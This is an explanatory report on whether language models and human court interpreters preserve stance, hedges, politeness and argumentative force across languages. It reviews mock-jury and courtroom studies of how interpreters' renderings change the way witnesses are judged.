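# Testing whether language models carry meaning and stance faithfully across languages

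## What it means to carry meaning and stance across languages

A language model is a program that generates text. People use these models to translate what others have said and to answer questions in many languages. Faithfulness in either task covers the facts and also the ways speakers show how sure they are, what they feel and how much respect they think the listener is due. Listeners use these signals to judge both the speaker and the claim. Linguists and philosophers have names for these layers of meaning, and one sentence of testimony is enough to introduce them.

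Suppose a Spanish-speaking witness to a road accident tells an English-speaking court:

> *Pues mire usted, señor, yo creo que el pobre hombre ya había parado el coche.*

The witness hedges with *yo creo* ("I think"), shows politeness with *usted* (the formal "you") and *señor*, and shows a little pity with *pobre* ("poor"). Here are three English renderings.

- Surer: "Well, sir, the poor man had definitely stopped the car already."
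- More formal: "Sir, I believe that the unfortunate gentleman had already brought the vehicle to a halt."
- Matched: "Well, sir, I think the poor man had already stopped the car."

In all three renderings, the car is stationary at the moment that matters. But a juror who hears the more certain one will probably picture a witness with a clear view of the road, and a juror who hears the formal one may picture somebody educated, or rehearsed, and rather cold. Neither juror can tell that the impression came from the translator. The formal rendering also expresses less pity, as it is hard to change one aspect of stance without affecting another.

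### Content and force

*Propositional content* is the state of affairs a speaker puts forward, apart from how the speaker puts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates it with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three share the proposition that the door is shut, which the speaker asks about, orders someone to make true, or asserts. Content is narrower than the message a speaker wants to get across. A subway passenger who says "You're standing on my foot" wants the other person to move, but the content is only that the other person is standing on the passenger's foot.

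Calling the surer rendering correct in content raises a problem, because "I think he had stopped" is, strictly, a statement about the witness's mind. If the car was still rolling, that statement could still be true, but "He had definitely stopped" would be false. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) quotes a rough formula from the linguist Gerald Gazdar: pragmatics is meaning minus truth conditions, the circumstances under which a sentence is true. Applied strictly, this formula makes "I think" part of the content. Linguists have revised the formula many times since 1979 and still disagree about where content ends and pragmatics begins. For testing translations, a practical distinction seems good enough. The court wants to know whether the car had stopped, which a photograph would settle, so the claim about the car is the content and "I think" qualifies the witness's commitment to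 it.

*Illocutionary force*, a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin, is the act a speaker performs with that content, such as asserting, asking, accusing or conceding. The words alone often don't determine the force. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat, but its grammar is always that of a plain statement, so force is distinct from grammatical mood. Force also differs from the effect on the listener, which Austin called perlocution. A speaker can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but can't persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you". The witness in the example is testifying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as asserting in one's capacity as a witness, and all three renderings are still testimony.

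Whether "definitely" changes the force depends on how narrowly one defines force. The philosophers John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken split it into seven components, and on their account two utterances have the same force only if they match on all seven. One component is strength, the difference between requesting and insisting, so the surer rendering might well fail to preserve force. It is simpler to use force for the kind of act and treat degree of commitment separately, which also avoids counting one translation mistake twice. But the two are not always easy to separate. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion but an odd one to a conjecture, so if *yo creo* marked something close to a guess, the surer rendering exposes the witness to a question that would have been odd after the original.

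### Stance, hedges and boosters

*Stance* is the attitude a speaker shows towards what is said or towards the listener. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, divides it into three components: evidentiality, or commitment to the reliability of a claim; affect, which includes emotions and other attitudes; and presence, the extent to which writers put themselves into the text. Hyland developed these for research articles, but they fit the witness's words well enough. *Creo* shows limited commitment and *pobre* shows feeling. *Yo* can add a little presence, because *creo* already means "I think" and the pronoun is optional. English requires the "I", so the matched rendering loses this difference.

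People can express an attitude they don't hold. One sociologist told Hyland that they wanted to stand behind a claim in print even when uncertain of it. A translator has access only to the expressed attitude, and should not change it to match what the person might really think. If a nervous witness sounds more doubtful than they are, a faithful translation sounds doubtful too.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "I think" or "perhaps". Hedging is easy to confuse with vagueness, which makes the content itself less exact. "The car was about thirty metres away" is vague about the distance, while "I think the car was thirty metres away" gives an exact figure with less commitment. Writers also use hedges to show deference and modesty towards colleagues who may disagree. The witness's *yo creo* might therefore mean "I am not certain", "I would not wish to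 contradict you, sir", or both. A translator who reads it as pure courtesy may feel free to drop it, losing any doubt it expressed.

A *booster* is a word or phrase, such as "clearly" or "definitely", that strengthens a speaker's commitment to a claim. It differs from an ordinary intensifier such as "very". Adding "very" to "the car was fast" means the car was faster, while adding "definitely" means the speaker is more certain that it was fast.

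Counting such words captures only part of a writer's stance. Writers can also carry stance through contrast, repetition or the way they join clauses, and Hyland points out that expert readers may find it significant when a writer chooses not to draw an obvious conclusion. A witness who describes the skid marks in detail and then says nothing about speed may have shown a stance without using a hedge.

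### Register

*Register* is the level of formality and politeness in a way of speaking. Linguists often use the word more broadly, for the variety of language that goes with an occupation or topic. In the University of Pennsylvania's account, for example, law and medicine each have their own register. The formal rendering, "brought the vehicle to a halt", is close to a register in this broader sense too, because it reads like a police report.

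Lancaster University's *Language Variation* distinguishes register from dialect by how quickly each changes. Dialect is semi-permanent and helps identify a person or group, while everyone shifts register many times a day as situations change. A translator who makes an informal witness sound formal misreports how the witness chose to address the court. Translating the testimony into rural Yorkshire English would be a different mistake, because it would suggest where the witness comes from and perhaps their social class.

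Formality and politeness usually go together, but not always. "Kindly remove yourself from the premises" is formal but cold, while "Sorry, love, could you budge up?" is informal but considerate.

### Argumentative force

Two statements with the same information can still lead a listener towards different conclusions. In *Slovenian Lectures*, the French linguist Oswald Ducrot compares "It's eight" with "It's only eight". A speaker can follow "It's eight" with either "so hurry" or "so take your time", but "so hurry" makes no sense after "It's only eight" unless the speaker adds a "but". In ICAR's *Orientation*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, saying that a patient has taken "a little food" suggests that the patient is getting better, while "little food" suggests that the patient is getting worse.

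*Argumentative force* is how strongly a text supports its conclusion for its reader, through connectives, emphasis, concessions and order. This is somewhat wider than Ducrot's notion, which mostly concerns the direction in which a statement points. Order matters because swapping what comes before and after "but" can change the conclusion. Calling a restaurant "good, but expensive" is an argument for eating elsewhere, while "expensive, but good" uses the same two facts to argue for going in. In the testimony, *ya* ("already") adds a little argumentative force by pointing towards the conclusion that the man had done what he should have, and in time. A translation with plain "had stopped the car" keeps the order of events but supports the defence less.

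Argumentative force is distinct from logical validity, as Ducrot insists, because the conclusion that "only" favors does not follow by any rule of inference. It is also distinct from illocutionary force, since a witness's statement is an assertion whether it helps one side a great deal or hardly at all. Argumentative force also depends on the question under discussion. ICAR's entry notes that "good, but expensive" reads differently when the issue is which restaurant to buy as an investment, so a tester who looks at isolated sentences may miss a connective's role in the argument.

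### Sameness of form and sameness of effect

*Pragmatic equivalence* means that a rendering matches its source in force, stance and effect as well as in content. This is close to Sandra Hale's standard of accuracy for court interpreters, which Angermeyer (2005) quotes in *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, a review of Hale's book of the same name. A word-for-word rendering can fail to meet it. The witness's answer would become something like "Well, look, sir, I think that the poor man already had stopped the car." This leaves nothing out, but "look, sir" tends to sound impatient in English. *Mire usted*, with its formal pronoun, can be a mild and courteous way to open an answer, so the literal version makes a polite witness sound testy.

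Politeness is often hard to translate because languages mark it in different places. Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* explains that adult German speakers who are not close address each other as *Sie* by default and keep *du* for relatives, friends and often colleagues. APiCS's *Politeness distinctions in second-person pronouns* lists similar pairs in French, Spanish and Russian. Modern English has only "you", so a translator going from German into English must drop the distinction or make up for it elsewhere, perhaps with "sir". In the other direction, the translator has to choose between *du* and *Sie* when the English speaker made no such choice, and so adds a social relationship to the text. Japanese speakers can mark politeness towards the listener on the verb, even when the sentence is not about the listener.

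A speaker's certainty is also hard to translate. Some languages have evidentials, grammatical markers of how the speaker knows something. In Turkish, a speaker who only heard about or inferred someone's arrival will normally use a different past-tense ending from one who saw it. A translator working into English can leave out this distinction, which makes hearsay sound like observation, or add "apparently", which often suggests scepticism that the Turkish ending may not.

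Even where two languages have matching hedges, people may use them at different rates, as researchers have found when they measured it. The rate matters because listeners learn what a hedge is worth. Take some invented figures. In language A, speakers who are sure of a claim say "I think" 60% of the time and speakers who are unsure say it 90% of the time. In language B the figures are 10% and 80%. A listener who starts out with even odds on whether the speaker is sure, and then hears "I think", should put the chance of doubt at

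- language A: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%
- language B: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

The phrase has the same dictionary meaning in A and B, but a translator who copies it from A into B makes the speaker sound much less certain. Reasoning from how likely a speaker was to choose certain words belongs to probabilistic pragmatics. Gvoždiak thinks this approach suits language models better than theories designed around human intentions.

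Translators have long disagreed about what a translation should preserve. The linguist and Bible translator Eugene Nida distinguished two approaches in *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964, excerpted on the website Bible Research). Formal equivalence matches the form and content of the source as closely as possible. Dynamic equivalence aims for the new audience to relate to the message as the first audience did. Nida's example is St Paul's instruction to greet one another "with a holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote about ancient customs. J. B. Phillips, aiming for a similar effect on modern readers, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around". That may suit a congregation, but a court translator who made a similar substitution would be altering the evidence. Pragmatic equivalence rules out such a change because it requires the content to match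 too.

According to *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996), Peter Newmark thought Nida's principle of equal effect too considerate of readers at the author's expense, and preferred closer translation of expressive texts even if some readers fail to understand. The same worry applies to testimony, where a translator might smooth a strange answer until it sounds natural. But if Spanish listeners would also have found the answer strange, smoothing it fails the test of equal effect too. The aim is to give the new listener the impression the original would have given, even if it is uncomfortable. This doesn't require agreement, since two listeners can form the same picture of how sure and how polite a witness is and still disagree about whether to believe the story.

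A century before Nida, Matthew Arnold objected that nobody can reproduce the effect of the *Iliad* on its first hearers, because "the Greeks are dead" and nobody knows what that effect was. He proposed asking scholars who knew Greek and had an ear for poetry whether the translation affected them as the original did. The objection is weaker for living languages, since the original audience is available. Researchers can play the Spanish to Spanish speakers and the English to English speakers and compare their impressions, or they can follow Arnold and ask bilinguals about both. But two groups may use a rating scale differently, and bilinguals' habits in one language may affect how they hear the other.

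### The model as translator and the model as speaker

So far, the stance has belonged to the witness, and the translator's job has been to preserve it. A language model that translates *yo creo* ("I think") as "definitely" fails as a translator because it changes someone else's stance. A bilingual can compare the English with the original Spanish and identify what was lost.

A model can also fail as a speaker. Suppose a user describes the accident and asks, first in Spanish and then in English, whether the driver was to blame. If the model answers "probably not" in one language and "certainly not" in the other, it has shown different stances on the same question, although it has not misreported anyone because there was no earlier speaker. The replies can also differ in verdict (blameless or at fault) or in act, as when the model answers in one language and declines in the other. Stance here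 means what a speaker shows, so one can describe these differences without deciding whether a model believes anything. Force depends on intention in people, and the workable substitute for a model is what a competent listener would take the reply to be doing.

The speaker case is harder to test. No original exists, so a researcher can only compare the answers with each other, and a mismatch does not show which answer is better. The translation of the question can also cause a mismatch. If the Spanish version is leading ("Don't you think the driver was to blame?") and the English one is neutral, the model may be responding to two different questions. Form is also hard to separate from effect, since extra hedges in one language might mean a less certain answer, or the same answer in the manner that speakers of that language expect. Finally, some differences are reasonable. A question about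 the legal driving age, asked in Icelandic, probably comes from someone in Iceland, so the model can reasonably answer for that country.

A model can succeed in one role and fail in the other. It could translate the witness's sentence perfectly but blame the driver only when asked in English, or give the same verdict in every language but drop the hedges from whatever it translates. The two failures can also compound. When an English-speaking lawyer asks a model to assess Spanish testimony, the reply contains both a translation and a judgment. If the model drops the hedge *yo creo* in translation, the lawyer sees only a confident assessment of a witness who seems confident.

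## How interpreters change the way witnesses are judged

Jurors may judge a witness by manner as well as content. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) quotes an instruction, which Californian lawyers could request, that jurors may consider a witness's "demeanor while testifying and the manner in which he testifies". When the witness speaks through an interpreter, jurors who don't know the original language have to judge much of that manner from the interpreter's English. Relying on the English distorts their judgment only if small words such as "I think" affect how listeners rate a speaker, and if interpreters change those words often enough to matter. Researchers have tested both conditions, mainly with *mock jurors*, who hear staged testimony and then rate the witness or give a verdict.

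### The same facts in two styles

Conley and colleagues recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, during the summer of 1974, and searched the more than 150 hours of tape for features of speech that tended to occur together. One group of features consisted of hedges, hesitations such as "uh" and "well", polite forms such as "sir", statements spoken with the rising tone of a question, and many intensifiers. Poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to talk this way, and women did so more than men, so the researchers called it the "powerless" style. Expert witnesses and well-educated men in white-collar jobs mostly did not use it. When asked how long she had waited for an ambulance, a witness using the powerless style answers, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes," while one using the powerful style answers, "Twenty minutes."

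The researchers took an excerpt of testimony that a woman had given in the powerless style at a manslaughter trial. Actors re-recorded it, copying her way of speaking as closely as they could, and then recorded it again with most of the powerless features removed. A second pair of tapes had a male witness. The listeners were 96 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina, who heard the testimony as part of a civil suit. An ambulance carrying a critically ill patient had collided with a car, the patient had died shortly afterwards, and the family was suing the ambulance company and the driver of the car. The witness was a friend and neighbour who had been riding with the patient. Each student heard one of the four tapes, took no notes and answered a questionnaire alone, on a scale from −5 to +5.

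| | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Features on the tape** | | | | |
| Hedges | 2 | 22 | 2 | 21 |
| Hesitation forms | 13 | 73 | 18 | 51 |
| Questions and questioning tone | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| "Sir" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Intensifiers | 0 | 35 | 0 | 31 |
| Length (minutes) | 7:31 | 9:30 | 7:43 | 9:39 |
| **Average rating** | | | | |
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
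| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Every rating was lower for the powerless version. The woman's ratings fell most on intelligence, from 2.57 to −0.23, and the man's fell most on competence. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the tenth, on how convincing the woman was, narrowly missed it. The students still believed the powerless witnesses on balance, as the ratings for telling the truth stayed well above zero.

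This is strong evidence that style matters, but it doesn't show that hedging does. The woman's 20 extra hedges came with 60 extra hesitations, 35 extra intensifiers and three uses of "sir", and her testimony took two minutes longer. The students may have been reacting mostly to hesitations such as "uh".

Conley and colleagues included intensifiers such as "definitely" and "surely", which are boosters in the sense used here, in the powerless style. The powerless witness therefore both weakened and strengthened her claims more often than the powerful one. The researchers' explanation is that when a speaker overuses such words, listeners learn not to take her seriously without them. If that is right, an interpreter who turns "I think" into "definitely" makes the witness sound surer in that sentence, but doing so repeatedly may not make her any more credible.

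*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) comes closer to isolating hedges. The researchers varied hedges and hesitations in a simulated trial and found that a speaker who used few of either seemed the most authoritative and attractive. The two features also affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to intensifiers or politeness, although hedges and hesitations often occur together in speech.

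Students answering questionnaires alone also differ from jurors, who deliberate together. Conley and colleagues argued that, according to other research, jurors' initial individual judgments are the main influence on a jury's final verdict, and that a first experiment only had to establish whether style made any difference.

### Politeness, formality and blame

Interpreters change a speaker's style, mostly without noticing. For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson spent seven months observing interpreted proceedings in American federal, state and municipal courts, and drew on 114 hours of Spanish-English recordings. The interpreters overwhelmingly saw vocabulary as their main linguistic problem and gave little thought to pragmatics. Yet they could make a lawyer's questions harsher or gentler than the original, and make a witness sound more or less cooperative.

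Interpreters could also shift blame. Spanish has several ways to describe a mishap without naming who caused it. A witness who says *se rompió el vaso* doesn't specify whether anyone broke the glass, and "the glass broke" preserves this in English. An interpreter who instead says "I broke the glass" makes the witness responsible, and one who says "the glass was broken by someone" attributes the break to an unidentified person.

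Berk-Seligson then played mock jurors Spanish testimony with different English interpretations, testing politeness, formality, hedging and passive voice separately. The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures* summarises findings on the same four features, drawing on a 1996 law-journal article by Gibbons and Grabau. Interpreters often turn a plain "No" into "No, sir", and mock jurors thought better of witnesses whose interpreted answers included "sir", "ma'am" or "miss". They also thought better of witnesses whose interpreters used more formal English than the Spanish warranted. Passive voice generally made a witness seem less intelligent or less trustworthy. Listeners took hedges and "well" as signs of uncertainty, so an interpreter who adds or drops them can change how credible the witness seems.

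The mock jurors' reactions to formality suggest that the rendering of the road-accident witness in which the "unfortunate gentleman" brought "the vehicle to a halt" would more likely have helped the witness than hurt them. Earlier, it seemed likely to make the witness sound rehearsed and cold. It would still be a mistranslation, and a harder one to catch, since neither the witness nor the witness's lawyer has much reason to complain about it.

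Berk-Seligson concludes in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (2002) that politeness plays an important role in how listeners see a witness, and that the interpreter can alter it. This seems to contradict the North Carolina finding that witnesses who used the powerless style, which includes saying "sir", did badly.

The feature counts largely resolve this. The female witness's powerless tape had 121 more of these features than her other tape, and three of them were "sir". For the man, it was four out of 91. Those few polite words could have helped both witnesses a good deal, and the other features would still have lowered their ratings. "Sir" was in the powerless category because low-status witnesses tended to use it along with hedges and hesitations, but nobody had shown that it did any harm by itself.

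The word's meaning probably matters too. "I think" weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, while "sir" shows respect for the person asking. "No, sir" is as firm a denial as "No", and a juror can hear the "sir" as the good manners expected in court. Nervous or low-status witnesses tend to express both deference and doubt, but listeners seem to favor witnesses who sound deferential and mark down those who sound doubtful. Counting "powerless features" to test a translation therefore puts changes that help the witness and changes that hurt into the same total.

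### From ratings to verdicts

A poor rating for a witness's intelligence matters less if the verdict stays the same. *Well…ah…* (Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000) examined verdicts by Hispanic jurors. A prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish with an English interpretation, with or without hedges and hesitations. Jurors convicted the defendant 47% of the time when the interpreted testimony had no hedges or hesitations, and 34% of the time when it had them.

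The witness was testifying for the prosecution, so their apparent doubt helped the defendant. An interpreter who tidied up the same testimony, perhaps just to make it easier to follow, would have helped the prosecution. Making a witness more credible usually hurts someone else's chances at trial, so a smoother rendering can do harm even when it is well meant.

The 13-point gap is an average over jurors who reacted differently depending on their dominant language, so it may not hold for other juries. Most of these jurors also spoke Spanish at least as well as English, so they could hear the witness hedge before the interpreter spoke. It is hard to tell whether the Spanish hedges or the English ones influenced them, and a jury that understands only English would have only the interpreter to go on. The style of the testimony mattered in this experiment, but guilty verdicts did not depend on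 whether the witness testified in English or through an interpreter.

### What interpreters drop and add

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how the interpretation would sound. Hale (2002), in *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses*, instead studied interpreters at work in Spanish–English court proceedings. She found that they tended to render the content of witnesses' answers accurately but constantly altered the style, sometimes to the witness's advantage and sometimes not.

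Hale's later book, which Angermeyer reviewed, draws on seventeen Local Court hearings in New South Wales. The interpreters left out many of the witnesses' repetitions, pauses, hedges and *discourse markers*, which are small words such as "well" or "so" that show how an utterance relates to what came before. They also added hesitations, repetitions and hedges, often because they were struggling to interpret. On average, the interpreters' English contained no more powerless features than the witnesses' Spanish.

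That average is less reassuring than it sounds, because it can miss a change in what the witness seems unsure about. Suppose a witness says "I think" before saying the car had stopped, the one fact they are unsure of, and the interpreter drops those words. A minute later, the interpreter says "uh" while trying to remember the English for *caja de cambios* (gearbox). Both versions have one powerless feature, but in English the witness seems sure that the car had stopped and unsure about the gearbox.

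Angermeyer criticises the book for running no significance tests on its courtroom counts. The transcripts also leave out intonation and the length of pauses, which can make a speaker sound much more doubtful. The interpreters' omissions are probably real, since studies of other trials and police interviews found that untrained interpreters often leave out hesitations, fillers, hedges and repetitions. The exact rates deserve less weight. Hale's list of powerless features differs from the North Carolina list by including repetitions, backtracking and grammatical errors, so the two sets of counts are not comparable.

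Interpreters preserved larger patterns in the testimony better. Hale found that they did not change whether a witness organised a story around rules or around relationships between people. Angermeyer doubts that this distinction is a matter of style, because the researchers who drew it were describing witnesses' attitudes towards the law.

Time pressure can't be the only reason for the omissions. Hale gave a written exercise to eleven court interpreters who were not in the recordings. Most had university training in interpreting, and Hale had taught many of them. Working on paper, without a witness waiting, they still left out many of the powerless features in the answers they translated. The group was very small, but it should have done well. They may have thought that "um" and "you know" were noise, or that nobody writes such things down.

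To find out how the changes affect listeners, Hale used *matched-guise* tests, in which people rate versions of a message that differ in language or style while the speaker or the content stays the same. Conley and colleagues recount a classic example from Montreal, in which Lambert and associates recorded bilinguals speaking once in English and once in French. Listeners judged the same people more negatively on most qualities when they spoke French. They were reacting to the language itself, which is a risk in any comparison across languages.

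The Spanish–English bilinguals among Hale's listeners rated the witnesses' original answers significantly differently from the interpreters' renderings. The other group, English-speaking law students, rated different English renderings of the same answer differently. Both groups preferred the powerful style. However, when a rendering kept the powerless features of the original, the two received similar ratings.

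This last result is the most useful one for testing translation. If moving from Spanish to English had itself changed the ratings, as moving from French to English did in Montreal, keeping the features would not have been enough to make the ratings match again. The result suggests that interpreters can achieve pragmatic equivalence, at least for this pair of languages and for features that both have. Whether interpreters should reproduce a style that listeners unfairly mark down is a separate, disputed question, as is what happens in the other direction, where interpreters also change the force of lawyers' questions.

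### The interpreter as a second speaker

Even when an interpreter faithfully reproduces a witness's words and hesitations, the jury hears them in another person's voice, and often sees that person standing next to the witness. In *consecutive* interpreting, the interpreter waits for the witness to stop before speaking. In *simultaneous* interpreting, the interpreter talks while the witness is still talking, sometimes from a booth out of the jury's sight.

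Researchers in Australia staged the same trial for 447 mock jurors in three versions, in which the accused spoke English, Spanish with consecutive interpreting, or Spanish with simultaneous interpreting. An actor played the interpreter from a memorised script, so the interpretation was the same in both modes. The jurors still saw the accused's evidence significantly more favourably with consecutive interpreting than in either of the other versions. They also found the prosecution less convincing with consecutive interpreting, although they found this mode more distracting. The mode made no difference to the verdict.

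A second Australian experiment used professional interpreters working live, with 240 mock jurors and two defendants, one speaking Spanish and the other Mandarin. On a seven-point scale, jurors rated the Spanish-speaking defendant's credibility at 3.67 when he testified in English, 3.95 with simultaneous interpreting and 4.50 with consecutive interpreting. The Mandarin-speaking defendant scored 2.75, 3.07 and 3.66 in the same three conditions. Different actors played the two defendants, and one tended to overact, so the gap between the languages means little. With consecutive interpreting, jurors who thought the interpreter credible also tended to think the defendant credible. This link disappeared when the interpreter was in a booth, which suggests that the defendant seemed more credible partly because of the poise of the interpreter standing beside him.

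The same jurors were poor judges of accuracy. They doubted the Mandarin interpreters more than the Spanish ones, even though professional assessors had scored the Mandarin interpreters higher for interpreting (75% against 64%). The Spanish interpreters spoke better English, and the difference in doubt disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. Jurors can notice a clumsy sentence, but they can't tell from the English alone that an interpreter has left out a hedge.

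An interpreter's accent can also affect how a witness is judged. In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom* (2011), Hale, Bond and Sutton found that listeners rated witnesses as more credible, honest, trustworthy and persuasive when the interpreter had a foreign accent. Earlier research had found that certain foreign accents count against witnesses who speak for themselves. The listeners were 224 people from Western Sydney, and almost two thirds of them were bilingual, so a foreign accent may have been familiar to them. The recordings also featured three interpreters with a foreign accent and only one without, so listeners may simply not have liked that one voice.

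Children's testimony shows more clearly that good interpreting can still change how a witness comes across. In *Mock jurors’ perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter*, 302 English speakers and, in a second study, 464 Spanish speakers listened to mock interviews with a seven-year-old and a fourteen-year-old. Half heard the children through an interpreter. The translations were verbatim, yet listeners rated the interpreted children as calmer and more comfortable with the interviewer. This may be because an interpreter's voice doesn't shake the way a frightened child's does.

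*Defending Yourself Through Someone Else* (2018) tested whether interpretation itself affects how mock jurors perceive a defendant. The jurors watched video-recorded testimony from a defendant accused of either robbery or sexual assault, who spoke either directly in English or through an interpreter. Interpretation did not change the jurors' perceptions as the researchers had predicted, but the interpreter's gender did influence how jurors' existing attitudes affected those perceptions.

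Older American results are mixed. In a 1986 experiment, student jurors found Spanish-speaking and Thai-speaking defendants more culpable when an interpreter translated their testimony. The interpreter used neutral tones that did not mirror the Spanish speakers' inflections. In a 2011 experiment in Dallas, mock jurors awarded more money to an injured plaintiff who testified through an interpreter than to one who spoke English.

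Taken together, these experiments don't show that having an interpreter either hurts or helps a witness. The interpreter may be visible or heard through a headset, the rendering may be careful or flat, and the jury may or may not share the witness's background. Some of these conditions raise a witness's credibility and others lower it, so an average effect near zero is not surprising. The evidence on style is more consistent. In repeated experiments, fewer hedges and hesitations made a witness more credible, with or without an interpreter.

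### Scoring interpreters on manner

*Specialised Experts in Court* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a speaker's manner 50 trained Mandarin–English interpreters could preserve. All had credentials from Australia's national certification body and at least two years of legal work. They interpreted a simulated drug-trafficking trial over Zoom, with actors playing the judge and lawyers in English and the defendant in Mandarin. Half of the roughly 50 speaking turns came from cross-examination. The researchers randomly assigned each interpreter to consecutive or simultaneous interpreting, and to audio only or audio with video.

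The scoring covered discourse markers in the lawyers' questions and, in the defendant's answers, Mandarin particles such as *ba* and *ne*, which can soften a statement or show the speaker's attitude to it. It also covered fillers, hedges, emotional or vulgar expressions, and shifts in politeness. Raters put each instance at one of three levels:

- Accurate: the rendering keeps the feature's full pragmatic force.
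- Partial: the meaning comes across, but with weaker force.
- Omitted or distorted: the feature is missing, neutralised or doing a different job.

For example, if a lawyer uses "so" to draw a conclusion from the last answer and the interpreter chooses a word that only means "next", the rendering counts as distorted. The raters combined the weighted scores and divided by the number of opportunities to give each interpreter an overall score for manner.

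This is a big improvement on counting words, because a rendering can score well without containing a literal equivalent. The boundary between the lower two levels is less clear. For example, Yi and colleagues score *wǒ juéde* ("I think") as partial if the interpreter turns it into a plain statement without the force of a hedge, and as omitted if the interpreter removes it. If the defendant said "I think he had left", both descriptions seem to fit "He had left". The two raters agreed very well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so they presumably had a rule for such cases, but another team would have to work it out for itself.

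More experienced interpreters tended to convey the speaker's manner more accurately. The rank correlation between years of experience and accuracy of manner was 0.375 for the lawyers' questions and 0.444 for the defendant's answers. Squaring the second figure gives about 0.2, so experience is associated with about a fifth of the variation in interpreters' rankings. This doesn't prove that practice teaches the skill, since interpreters who are bad at it may leave the profession sooner, but the interviews fit the idea of learning on the job. An interpreter with twelve years in court said that an "um" or a sigh can show that someone is unsure or scared, while one with a lower certification admitted leaving out many fillers because it wasn't clear that they mattered.

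Neither certification nor specialised training predicted accuracy. The certification result means almost nothing, because 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same level, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation between specialised training and accuracy was 0.144, but with only 50 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.41, so training could be useless or could matter about as much as experience.

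In the abstract on the journal's website, Yi and colleagues write that "better-trained and more experienced interpreters" performed significantly better, and the article's conclusion also credits formal training. However, the statistical results support only the claim about experience, so the abstract should not be cited as evidence for the additional training that the article recommends. Better training may still be a good idea, particularly if it covers hedges and discourse markers, which Yi and colleagues think existing courses neglect.

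Consecutive interpreters preserved manner significantly better than simultaneous ones, probably because a simultaneous interpreter has to listen and speak at once. One simultaneous interpreter described features that "happened in a split second". Across the whole group, 82% said they would actively reproduce discourse markers and stylistic features, so the losses were not due to a lack of intent. The interpreters also agreed far more with pragmatic equivalence as a strategy than with omission.

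Video may also have helped. Yi and colleagues describe its effect as not significant, but their analysis gives a p-value of 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The other figures they report for that comparison are consistent with 0.016, so their description is probably the mistake. But some interpreters who worked without video said they concentrated better with no moving images to distract them.

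In the Australian jury experiments, simultaneous interpreting gave results closer to those of a defendant speaking English, which seems to conflict with the advantage of consecutive interpreting. But in the trial with 447 jurors, the actor playing the interpreter had memorised a faithful script, so the simultaneous version kept all the hedges and fillers that a real interpreter under pressure would probably drop. A court that chooses consecutive interpreting is likely to get a more accurate version of how the witness spoke, and its jury is likely to think somewhat better of the witness than it would have without an interpreter.

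## What a faithful rendering of testimony requires of people and machines

Interpreters often smooth the way a witness speaks, and jurors tend to trust smoother testimony more. Neither finding settles whether an interpreter should leave the hesitations in. Hale argues that they should. In the definition that Angermeyer quotes from her book, an accurate rendering keeps the speaker's intention and illocutionary force, so that the new listener perceives the message and its author much as a listener to the original would. The argument has four steps:

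1. The way witnesses speak affects how credible they seem.
2. The court should receive the impression that a listener to the original would receive.
3. Interpreters can reproduce a manner of speaking in another language.
4. So interpreters should reproduce it, including hesitation and other features that make a witness look weak.

The experiments on hedges and hesitations support the claim that manner of speaking affects how credible listeners find a witness, though some of those reactions may be unfair. Most of the disagreement, however, is about the moral question of what the court ought to hear.

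### Which listener to match

The usual argument for preserving the original impression is equality. Mikkelson (1998), in *Towards a Redefinition of the Role of the Court Interpreter*, describes a model code for American state courts that aims to put people with limited English in the same position as similar people who face no language barrier. She takes this to mean that they should have no advantage over English speakers either. She is discussing how much a defendant understands, but the reasoning extends to testimony. The jury hears every "um" in an English-speaking witness's answer, so it should hear those of a Spanish-speaking witness too.

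Standards for faithful interpreting differ on whose impression the interpreter should match. Hale's definition refers to a listener who speaks the source language, while the Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) refers to the impression jurors would get if they could understand the witness directly. Suppose a Korean witness answers an older lawyer's accusation with a courteous phrase meaning "that may be so". A Korean listener might hear good manners, but a juror who knew the language and not its conventions of politeness might hear a partial admission. An interpreter following Hale would look for polite English that concedes nothing. One following the California guidance would probably translate the phrase closely and let the lawyers ask what the witness meant.

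The Californian version is easier for the other side to check, and it keeps interpreters from acting as cultural experts. Hale's version is closer to pragmatic equivalence, and it is fairer to the witness if the interpreter has judged the courtesy correctly. For a false start or a plain "I'm not sure", the choice rarely matters, because both listeners would hear doubt.

### How much style survives translation

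Interpreters can't be obliged to reproduce more of a speaker's style than is possible. *Translatability of speech style in court interpreting* (2011), which concentrates on Korean, tested how feasible it is to reproduce hesitations, repetitions, incoherence, inexplicitness and non-standard language. It used real courtroom examinations and translations by experienced conference interpreters and translators. Faithful rendering proved highly demanding, and the study concludes that time pressure and differences between languages may limit how much style an interpreter can carry over.

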